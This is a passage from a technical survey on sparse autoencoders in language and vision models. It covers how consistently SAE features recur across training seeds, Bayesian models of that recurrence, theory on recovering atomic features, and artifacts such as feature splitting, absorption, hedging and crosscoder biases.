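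With a fixed prior, BeFOND converges to the mean-field row of the rain-and-sprinkler table, but Vafaii and colleagues ran it on Gemma with a "rolling" prior, which uses the probabilities from each step as the prior for the next even though the activation stays the same. This counts the same evidence repeatedly, and they acknowledge that it is not ordinary Bayesian conditioning on one observation. If each step were exact, $T$ steps would raise the likelihood to the power $T/\beta$. The 524,288-latent model used ten steps and $\beta = 1.5$, which gives a power of 6.7. In the lawn example with the uninformative roof, that power would raise the probability of exactly one cause from 57 percent to 99.997 percent. The actual steps are approximate, so the effect may be smaller, but there is good reason to expect overconfidence.

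BeFOND also lacks several parts of a full Bayesian feature allocation model. It has no prior over the number of features, because its designers choose the size of the dictionary, and it treats the latents as independent in both the prior and the approximate posterior. Vafaii and colleagues plan to add pairwise dependence between latents. Until then, two latents with the same vector could receive probabilities near 1 and 0 even when the data can't distinguish them.

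For questions of sharing, BeFOND's most important omission is a posterior over the dictionary. BeFOND can estimate the probability that latent 17 is on for a French token, but it assumes that latent 17's vector is correct and represents one feature. Whether English and French negation share a vector depends on the dictionary, and BeFOND gives only a single best estimate of the dictionary. An exact posterior over the dictionary would be very large. Even with a known allocation, the covariance matrix for 524,288 vectors has about 275 billion entries, which take up roughly a terabyte in single precision.

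Training several times from different seeds takes less compute and also shows how much the dictionary varies. BeFOND's RAVEL score had a standard deviation of only 0.001 across three seeds, but dictionaries with the same score can contain different latents.

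## How often do sparse autoencoders find the same feature again?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed. 42 percent of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart in the other. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

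Many of the latents without a counterpart looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, while the closest latent in the other SAE responded to punctuation. Training more SAEs produced the missing counterparts only slowly. With nine SAEs, each trained from a different seed, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

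Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them fire on each token, and rose when they trained the SAEs for longer. SAEs that penalise the sum of the latents' strengths overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active.

### What counts as a match

Latents have no natural order, so researchers have to pair up the latents of two autoencoders before counting how many they share. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They run it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder columns, and count a latent as shared only if it has the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

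Requiring one-to-one matches makes little difference, since taking each latent's nearest neighbour gave almost the same share. The threshold, however, has a large effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared an SAE trained on 50 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations with one trained on 500 million. Pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner for 83 percent of latents, but only 29 percent also passed the threshold.

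Some studies report an average similarity instead of the share of features found again. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs can be quite consistent, and reports a mean cosine of 0.80 between paired decoder columns for TopK SAEs on language model activations. That mean could result from every pair having a cosine of 0.80, in which case all of them would pass a 0.7 threshold, or from 80 percent of pairs being identical and the rest perpendicular.

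Other studies match latents using the decoder alone. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) does this for 96 SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) does it for three, and counts a latent as stable only if both of the other SAEs contain a match.

| Study | Comparison | Rule | Result |
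|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two seeds, Llama 3 8B | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 against 500 million tokens, Gemma 2 2B | The same | 29% |
| Lim and colleagues | Three seeds, Pythia 70M | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 96 seeds, GPT-2 | Decoder cosine at least 0.7, averaged over the other runs | about 75% |
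| Song and colleagues | Several seeds | No threshold | mean cosine of 0.80 |

The models, layers and dictionary sizes also differ, so we can't tell from the table which kind of SAE is most stable. But matches at 0.7 seem to be real. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary, no pair reached the threshold. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their activation strengths, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

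### A reappearance rate for each latent

An overall percentage doesn't tell an analyst whether one particular latent is likely to come back. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated this directly. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active on every token. They then took one SAE as the anchor and computed a reappearance rate for each of its latents:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(w_i, w_j^{(r)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

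Here $w_i$ is the latent's decoder column, $w_j^{(r)}$ is column $j$ in run $r$, and the indicator is 1 if run $r$ contains a match. The rate averaged about 0.75, but its distribution has two peaks, and few latents had a rate near the average. Gerasimov and colleagues define a latent as stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. In their SAE comparison for this setting, 52 percent of latents were stable and 10 percent were unstable.

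Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8 percent by ten billion tokens. The share also depended on the model and layer. It was 1 percent in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 22 percent in layer 4 of GPT-2, and 47 percent for an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

More stable SAEs often reconstruct activations less accurately. In an SAE with the standard penalty on GPT-2, 81 percent of latents were stable and almost none were unstable, but the SAE explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for the TopK SAE. Within TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents improved reconstruction and reduced stability. In an extreme case, Lim and colleagues found that only 3 percent of latents were stable in an SAE on Pythia 70M with 256 active latents per token. Most of that SAE's latents rarely or never fired, but even among the rest,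 only about 16 percent were stable.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable latent, their classifier ranked the stable one higher about 87 percent of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's decoder column lies to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions tended to reappear after retraining, although the researchers had expected isolated latents to be more stable.

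### What the unstable latents do

An analyst could discard unstable latents if they were only noise. Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much these latents matter by removing latents and measuring the harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions. Unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, against 0.44 percent for stable ones), so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Four unstable latents together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent, which slightly favoured finding an effect of the unstable ones. Removing the unstable latents still did much less harm on both measures than removing the stable ones.

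Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents often concern spelling, such as words starting with "wr". The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of these descriptions and in 11 percent of those for stable latents. Stable latents more often track phrases and grammatical constructions. One responds to "no longer" and related negations, which is mildly encouraging for an analyst interested in negation, although a stable latent for an English phrase may not respond to equivalent phrases in other languages.

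Different runs may also use different latents to represent the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues computed the main directions spanned by one run's unstable decoder columns, and found that these captured other runs' unstable columns nearly as well as those of the original run. They call this a reproducible subspace. It is large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768, compared with about 620 for stable latents. Two random directions in a 450-dimensional space practically never have a cosine of 0.7, so we can infer little about any individual direction from the subspace.

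They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 had unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane, and each activation was the sum of eight features. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. The experiment shows that a crowded plane can make latents unstable, but arbitrary choices of direction within the plane probably don't fully explain the low rate. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, so if each run placed 20 latents in the plane at random, almost every direction would have a match. Placing only about one latent there per run would give a rate of about 0.25.

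Part of the instability comes from the encoder. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder's single pass with a separate optimisation for each activation. Compared with the average of six SAE designs, this improved consistency across seeds by 17.6 percent for dictionaries and 35.9 percent for the latents' strengths. This part of the seed dependence is therefore not evidence about whether the language model has definite features.

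### A beta-Bernoulli model of training runs

The results of repeated training form a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each run and a column for each latent of the anchor SAE. This is the kind of data that feature allocation models describe. The simplest version gives each latent its own reappearance probability:

$$\theta_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(a, b), \qquad y_{rk} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\theta_k),$$

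where $y_{rk}$ is 1 if run $r$ contains a match for latent $k$. If $x$ of $n$ further runs contain a match, the posterior mean of $\theta_k$ is $(a+x)/(a+b+n)$.

No published study appears to fit this model to SAEs, but the figures from Gerasimov and colleagues allow a rough fit. With $a = 0.45$ and $b = 0.15$, the mean probability is 0.75, about 52 percent of latents have a probability above 0.95, and about 7 percent have one below 0.05, which is close to the reported 52 and 10 percent. Because the distribution is so concentrated near 0 and 1, a few runs are very informative.

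| Further runs | Runs with a match | Estimated probability of reappearing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.08 |

We can also use the model to compare studies that used different numbers of runs. Given the average rate of 75 percent on GPT-2, the probability that two further runs both contain a match is 0.75 × 0.91, or 0.68. This reduces the gap between the GPT-2 result and the 64 percent that Lim and colleagues found in both other runs from 11 percentage points to 4.

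A better test of the model is to predict a result that was not used to fit it. Paulo and Belrose found 42 percent overlap between two SAEs on Pythia 160M. If we keep $a + b = 0.6$ from the GPT-2 fit and change only the mean, to 0.42, the model predicts that 34 percent of latents will be missing from all eight other runs. Paulo and Belrose found about 35 percent. The agreement is surprisingly close given that the language models and matching rules differ, and it may be partly luck. They also found that the share of latents unique to one run seems to level off above zero as runs are added. In this model it falls slowly towards zero, and nine runs are too few to tell which is right.

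An IBP with training runs as its customers gives the same kind of distribution. In the power-law version, the probability that a feature of the first run recurs follows $\mathrm{Beta}(1-\sigma,\ \beta+\sigma)$. Setting $\sigma = 0.55$ and $\beta = -0.4$ reproduces the fit exactly ($\beta$ can be negative if it is greater than $-\sigma$). Without the power law, the distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(1, \beta)$, and matching the mean requires $\beta = 1/3$. This version gives only 2 percent of latents a recurrence probability below 0.05 and 37 percent a probability above 0.95, so it misses most of the lower peak.

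All these versions treat the latents as independent given their probabilities. This assumption is doubtful for unstable latents that share a subspace, because a run that finds one set of directions there may be less likely to find another. The estimated probabilities for single latents could still be good, but multiplying them would not reliably give the probability that a whole group reappears.

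### When theory says dictionaries should agree

Training on more data does not necessarily make runs converge. Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on samples of different sizes approach the same dictionary as the samples grow, but they assumed that the loss has a single best dictionary, up to the order of its columns, and that training finds it. Whether such a dictionary exists depends on the activations.

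Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which it does. Suppose that every activation is exactly $f(x) = Az(x)$, where $A$ has $M$ columns of unit length and $z(x)$ has at most $K$ non-zero entries, none of them negative. They add two conditions:

- **Lower restricted isometry:** for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. Two different sets of strengths can then never produce the same activation.
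- **Richness:** for every set of $K$ features, the inputs on which no others are active produce strengths that vary in all $K$ dimensions. They can't all lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

Under these conditions, by the uniqueness theorem, no other dictionary satisfying the isometry condition can reproduce all the activations with fewer than $K$ active features per input. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ columns would need at least $2K$ active features on some inputs. Any dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ must have the same columns as $A$, though possibly in a different order. Peng and colleagues call the features in $A$ atomic.

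Both conditions are hard to meet. Richness requires every combination of $K$ features to occur, but a feature for French text and one for Chinese text may never be active together. The isometry condition implies that no two columns have a cosine above $1-\gamma^2$. It therefore assumes that there are no duplicate columns, so an analyst cannot use the theorem to decide whether two latents are duplicates. The older uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues adapt specifies how many activations are enough, which is about $10^{363}$ for 16,384 latents with 64 active. Fewer may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

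A real SAE is also likely to have fewer latents than the model has features, and it reconstructs activations only approximately. The second main result of Peng and colleagues, the recovery principle, covers this case. It assumes that:

- Exactly $K$ features are active on each input, and their strengths have a probability density that is bounded above and below.
- Whenever one feature is active, any other given feature is absent with at least some fixed probability.
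- The learned dictionary has $m$ columns, satisfies the isometry condition, uses at most $K$ of them per input, and has a loss within a constant factor of the best possible.

Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these fractions over all features except the $m$ most common. For any required accuracy there is then a constant $C$, which doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$, such that the dictionary recovers every feature with

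$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

A feature is recovered if some dictionary column points close to its direction and some latent fires on nearly the same inputs as the feature. Common features are recovered first, and larger dictionaries recover more of them. If prevalence falls with rank as $\text{rank}^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, where $m$ is the dictionary size. For $\alpha = 2$ this is the square root of $m$, so a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many features.

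### Different dictionary sizes and different data

The recovery principle predicts that latents in a small SAE will reappear in larger ones, and that SAEs trained on different data will share the features that are common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so these results don't cover the token-by-token activations of a model that generates text, which Peng and colleagues call a natural next step to test. They matched decoder columns one to one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is a looser rule than the one Paulo and Belrose use.

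In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 percent of the latents for the Gemini model and 69 percent for the Nemotron model had a matching decoder column in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. Matching by activation patterns instead gave 60 percent for Gemini and 66 percent for Nemotron. These shares are far above what the square-root guarantee suggests, so the results support the general idea of a stable core of features but don't closely test the theorem's bound.

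For the Gemini model, changing the seed at a size of 32,768 lost almost as many latents as changing the size. Only 54 percent of latents matched across two seeds, while 48 percent had a match in both bigger SAEs. At a size of 4,096, 87 percent matched across seeds. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports that in a model of chemical structures, more than 80 percent of first-layer latents reappeared in an SAE twice the size, even at a stricter threshold of 0.9, but only 55 to 65 percent did in deeper layers.

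To vary the data, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Two collections came from separating Wikipedia-based datasets from the rest, two came from splitting the datasets at random, and the fifth combined them all and added multilingual text. Between 26 and 59 percent of latents matched, depending on which two SAEs were compared. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the match rate was mostly 0 and never more than 15 percent. As the theory predicts, latents common in both collections were much more likely to match.

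These overlaps are a rough guide to the prior for contexts. In the two-parameter IBP, each feature of the first context also appears in the second with probability $1/(\beta+1)$. An overlap of 26 percent corresponds to $\beta \approx 2.8$, and 59 percent to $\beta \approx 0.7$. The default for Tetris, $\beta = 1$, implies an overlap of 50 percent, which is within this range.

The conversion is only an illustration, because the overlaps also depend on the seed. Interpolating between the two sizes above suggests that perhaps 65 percent of latents would match across seeds at a size of 16,384. If changing the seed and changing the data remove latents independently, changing the data alone would leave an overlap of 40 to 91 percent, and $\beta$ would be between 0.1 and 1.5. An analyst who used the raw overlaps without correcting for the seed would underestimate how much the contexts share.

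### Is a reappearance rate a posterior probability?

A feature's reappearance rate measures how often a particular training procedure arrives at a similar direction when the data are held fixed. This differs from a posterior, which measures how well the data support each possible dictionary, so a rate of 0.75 does not mean there is a 75 percent probability that the feature is real.

A latent's reappearance rate across seeds can be very different from its posterior probability. Suppose training ends in one of two dictionaries equally often, and one fits better by 0.001 nats per token. A latent found only in the better dictionary has a reappearance rate of 0.5. Over a billion tokens, the difference in fit adds up to a million nats, so with even prior odds, an exact posterior would put almost all its probability on the better dictionary. The posterior could still be wrong, because both dictionaries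 might describe the activations poorly. The spread across seeds may even be the more sensible measure of uncertainty.

Reappearance rates also leave out some sources of error. In the seed studies by Gerasimov, Lim and Paulo and their colleagues, every run used the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes latents easier to match. Retraining on resampled data would add some of the missing variation, much as bagged posteriors do for Bayesian models, but it would not reveal a bias that affects every run. For example, *Priors in Time* points out that SAEs assume the number of concepts needed to describe an activation stays roughly constant through a text. If concepts accumulate as a text goes on, every SAE will tend to miss some of them, whatever its seed.

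Agreement between runs is still evidence about the model, because it isn't simply a product of SAE training. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the share of stable features collapsed. Song and colleagues also checked agreement against known features, using artificial data built from 16 directions in eight dimensions with three active at a time. As agreement between TopK SAEs rose, so did their recovery of the true directions, which reached an average cosine similarity of 0.97. But those SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and nobody knows either for a language model.

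The matching rule can also hide differences between runs in whether a feature is shared across contexts. One run might learn a single latent halfway between the English and French negation directions, while another learns one latent for each language. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.64, the halfway latent easily passes the 0.7 threshold with both. All three latents then count as having reappeared, even though only the first run has a shared negation latent.

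An analyst should therefore record, for each run, whether one latent handles negation in both languages, and apply the beta-Bernoulli model to those records. If 70 of 100 runs contain such a latent, the estimate of about 0.7 can be a well-calibrated probability that the next run will contain one. It is not the probability that the language model itself uses one direction for both languages, because if the model uses two close directions, an SAE may merge them in most runs.

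## What makes one feature look like several?

Training an SAE from many seeds reveals errors that vary between runs, but not errors that recur in every run because the training objective rewards them. These recurring errors can make a feature that a language model shares between English and French look like two features, or make two features look like one.

### Splitting

In a wide dictionary, several specific latents can replace a general one. Suppose that negation adds $0.8c + 0.6e$ to the activation on an English token and $0.8c + 0.6f$ on a French one. Here $c$ is a direction common to both languages, $e$ and $f$ each belong to one language, and all three are perpendicular unit vectors. The two contributions have a cosine of 0.64, which was also the average for negation in Gemma-3-4B. At least two dictionaries reconstruct both contributions exactly:

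- One has separate latents for $c$, $e$ and $f$. Every negated token then needs two latents, with a total strength of 1.4.
- The other has one latent for $0.8c + 0.6e$ and one for $0.8c + 0.6f$. Every negated token needs one latent, with a strength of 1.

The second dictionary is sparser whether the objective counts active latents or sums their strengths. But it has no latent for the common direction, and neither of its latents fires on negation in both languages, even if every later layer reads only $c$. A narrower dictionary might merge the two contributions into one latent, so the choice of width can determine whether negation appears as one feature or two before anyone examines the model.

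Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a mild case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". To detect such splits, researchers train a classifier on the best single latent and then add a second. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the usual rule, which counts a split if the second latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

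A dictionary can split a feature even when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data had only two true features, the centres of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents for penalty weights up to about 7.

### Absorption

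A general latent can also remain in the dictionary but stop activating wherever a more specific latent activates. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and they reproduced it in a small simulation. In the simulation, a general feature with direction $w_1$ occurs on 25 percent of inputs, and a specific feature with direction $w_2$ occurs on 5 percent, always together with the general one. Both features have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular.

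Shi and colleagues give a simple family of SAEs that shows why absorption pays. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, let the encoder vectors be $u_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2$ and $u_2 = w_2$, and let the decoder columns be $d_1 = w_1$ and $d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1$. On an input with both features, the latents have strengths $1-\delta$ and 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2,$$

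which is exact for every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of both features and $p_{10}$ the probability of the general one alone, the expected sum of strengths is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, the penalty falls from 0.30 at $\delta = 0$ to 0.25 at $\delta = 1$, where the general latent no longer fires if the specific feature is present. Many SAEs force decoder columns to have length 1. The specific latent then needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls only to 0.27, which is still lower than without absorption.

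*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains this more generally. Dictionary learning recovers a feature stably if switching it off leaves the range of the other features unchanged. A general feature and its special case don't meet this condition, because switching off the general feature also switches off the special case.

Suppose the general feature is negation and the specific one is something that only French negation has. After absorption, the negation latent fires on English but not on French, and the French latent's direction includes negation. The model has one shared negation feature, but a count of latents that fire in both languages would miss it. Comparing decoder columns doesn't help much either, because $w_1$ and $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ have a cosine of 0.71. Under the earlier Bayes factor for 2,304 dimensions and $r = 0.9$, that is about 190 nats of evidence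 for two separate directions.

In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seems to detect tokens beginning with "s", with an F1 of 0.81, but doesn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its decoder column contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the "short" latent badly impaired the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers projected the "starts with S" direction out of the latent before removing it, the removal had no significant effect.

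Across hundreds of SAEs, average absorption rates on this spelling task reached about 35 percent. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured rates for BatchTopK SAEs of 19 percent on Gemma 2 2B, 15 percent on Llama 3 8B and under 1 percent on Qwen3 8B. These figures cover only first letters, so they can't be taken as rates for features in general. Shi and colleagues also point out that the original measure depends on thresholds set by hand and has no estimate of its false positives.

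### Hedging

Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features, because reconstructing two features imperfectly can reduce the squared error more than reconstructing one of them perfectly.

In one of their examples, a single latent has to represent two perpendicular features. The general feature occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and together with the specific one on 10 percent. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, the average squared error is 0.1. Tilting it 17 degrees towards the specific feature reduces the error to 0.07, the minimum for a latent without bias terms that uses the same vector to encode and decode. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the tilt, because the specific feature never occurs alone and so the latent still fires on the same inputs.

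Features that tend to exclude each other also produce hedging, but the latent then contains a negative amount of the missing feature. For example, a token is rarely both French and Chinese, so a latent for French in a narrow SAE might include some "not Chinese". Part of its response would then depend on which other languages were in the training data.

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the original and the extended version. They measured how far the old decoder columns had moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. Movement beyond the random level suggests that the old latents had represented parts of the new features. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. Narrowing a dictionary to avoid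 absorption therefore increases hedging.

A strong sparsity penalty can also cause a false merge when several specific features are active together. *HiPACE* (2026) compares representing $k$ active members of a family separately with using only their common direction. The common direction is cheaper once the penalty exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of each member's specific part. This is what we get if each active latent costs $\lambda$ and each lost specific part adds $\alpha^2$ to the error. With two members and $\alpha = 0.6$, the switch comes at $\lambda = 0.72$. *HiPACE* calls this absorption too, although here the general direction replaces the specific ones.

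### Near-duplicates

Duplicates also appear when an SAE is allowed to use more latents than a token needs. Suppose a token has one feature with direction $w$ and strength $t$, but a TopK SAE can activate two latents. It can place two columns 20 degrees to either side of $w$, in the same plane, and activate each with strength $0.53t$. The sideways parts cancel and the reconstruction is exact. The two columns have a cosine of 0.77, so an analyst could easily mistake them for two related features. A penalty on total strength would be 6 percent higher for this pair than for a single latent, but a TopK SAE has no such penalty.

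Song and colleagues tested the choice of sparsity on artificial data with 40 features, eight of them active at a time. The SAE recovered the true features best when it also used eight latents at a time. Allowing too few reduced recovery more than allowing too many. Allowing too many lowered recovery gradually, and the team associates it with near-duplicates. Extra latents in the dictionary have a related effect. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the average cosine similarity was 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between runs, because different runs can learn different near-copies.

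Reconstruction error is a poor guide to the right number of active latents. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs whose latents mixed several features reconstructed the data much better than an SAE built from the true features. The average cosine similarity between decoder columns was a better guide, because it was lowest when the number of active latents was correct.

| Error | Main cause | Gets worse with | What a comparison of English and French may show |
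|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Sparsity | A wider dictionary | One latent for each language |
| Absorption | Sparsity | A wider dictionary | A general latent that is silent on French |
| Hedging | Reconstruction | A narrower dictionary | One latent for two different features |
| Near-duplicates | Too many active latents | A looser limit on active latents | Two similar latents that fire together |

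These calculations show which dictionaries the objective prefers, but training may not find them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 SAEs trained on artificial data with nested features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the SAEs recovered the full dictionary or merged the features in the way theory predicts. An analyst therefore can't assume that every failure will be one of the four in the table, or correct for failures with a formula.

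### Crosscoders: shared or exclusive?

Researchers have studied the choice between "shared" and "exclusive" features most closely in crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models, usually a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. Both models process the same text. Each latent $j$ has one strength $f_j$ per token but two decoder columns, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, one for each model's activation. If the base column has length zero, the latent is classed as "chat-only", and the natural reading is that chat training created the concept.

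Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this reading is often wrong. The original crosscoder penalises

$$\sum_j f_j \big( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \big),$$

which can turn a shared concept into a chat-only latent in two ways.

One cause is complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1, and the concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation but only 0.2 to the base model's. The best length $c$ for the base column minimises $(0.2 - c)^2 + \lambda c$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the base column shrinks to zero and the chat column to 0.75. The latent then appears chat-only, even though the concept is present in both models.

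The other is latent decoupling, in which one chat-only latent and one or more base latents represent the same concept. If the concept has length 1 in both models, a single shared latent adds 1 + 1 to the loss, and so does a pair of latents, one chat-only and one base-only. Similarly, an SAE's loss is the same whether it has one negation latent or an English copy and a French copy. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine of 1.

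They test for both errors by asking how well a chat-only latent explains the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$. The best scaling factor is an ordinary least-squares estimate,

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\; d^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \sum_i f(x_i)^2},$$

and $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is the same with the chat model's activations. Their ratio is near 0 for a truly chat-specific latent and near 1 for one that is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example it is 0.2, which reveals the base model's smaller contribution. To find the cause, Minder and colleagues compute the ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part that it misses. A high ratio in the missed part indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio in the reconstructed part indicates decoupling.

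For the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents. Most failed the test, which required a ratio below 0.2 in the missed part and below 0.5 in the reconstructed part. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising column lengths. Training therefore no longer pushes column lengths towards zero. The limit also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive latents count twice towards it and a shared latent counts once. Most of the chat-only latents in this crosscoder passed the test.

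They also added latents to the base model's activations and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the tested latents that looked most chat-specific by column length closed 50 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens of a reply, compared with 6 percent for the other half. In the original crosscoder, column length didn't identify the important latents.

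Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, argue that standard crosscoders are instead biased towards shared features, because a latent that improves the reconstruction of both models reduces the loss more than one that helps a single model. In a simulation with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, crosscoders consistently learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. The two studies are compatible. Penalising column lengths creates false exclusive latents, but Jiralerspong and Bricken's standard crosscoder uses BatchTopK instead of that penalty, which leaves a preference for shared latents.

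Their alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, reserves part of the dictionary for each model and prevents those latents from reconstructing the other model's activations. In the simulation it recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it labelled as exclusive. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, it found several Qwen features for Chinese government narratives where the standard crosscoder found one broad feature. The designer chooses how much of the dictionary to reserve (5 percent in that comparison), and this choice works like a prior on exclusivity that the data can't revise.

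Crosscoders compare two models on the same token, so duplicate latents fire together and use two of the limited number of activations that BatchTopK allows, which discourages duplication. Within one model, English and French copies of a negation latent fire on different tokens, so BatchTopK does not discourage them. An analyst could imitate a crosscoder by pairing translated sentences, but would first have to decide which French token corresponds to which English one.

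### Independent patches and fragmented concepts

The penalties above treat each token separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) studies the effect of this on DINOv2, a vision model that divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each. Shuffling the patches, along with their latents, leaves an SAE's loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't favour one latent that covers a whole staircase over several that each cover scattered pieces of it. In practice, latents often fail to activate on some patches inside the object they seem to detect, and neighbouring patches of one region activate different latents.

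Spatial-SAE splits each patch's code into a smooth part, which neighbouring patches tend to share, and a local part for details such as edges. It recovered known concepts better than ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 artificial settings. The spatial prior accounts for some of the improvement, since removing it from the same two-part model lowered F1 by up to 6.9 points. On real images, the TopK version's score for matching labelled objects rose from 57.5 to 65.4, but reconstruction of the activations got worse, mainly in fine spatial detail.

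### Would an Indian buffet process do the same?

The IBP also ignores how patches are arranged. It treats them as exchangeable, so a feature that covers one compact region is exactly as probable as one scattered over the same number of patches. But each patch that has a feature makes that feature more probable on the others, which makes it less probable that the feature is split into fragments.

Suppose an image has 256 patches and an object covers 64 of them. With $\alpha = 64$, the IBP formula makes one feature on all 64 patches more probable than two features on 32 each by a factor of about $10^{19}$, or 45 nats. As in the earlier negation example, most of this factor comes from the number of ways to divide the patches in two. But the posterior will still favour two features if the top and bottom of the object differ enough for two vectors to improve the fit by more than 45 nats, which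 is an average of only 0.7 nats per patch.

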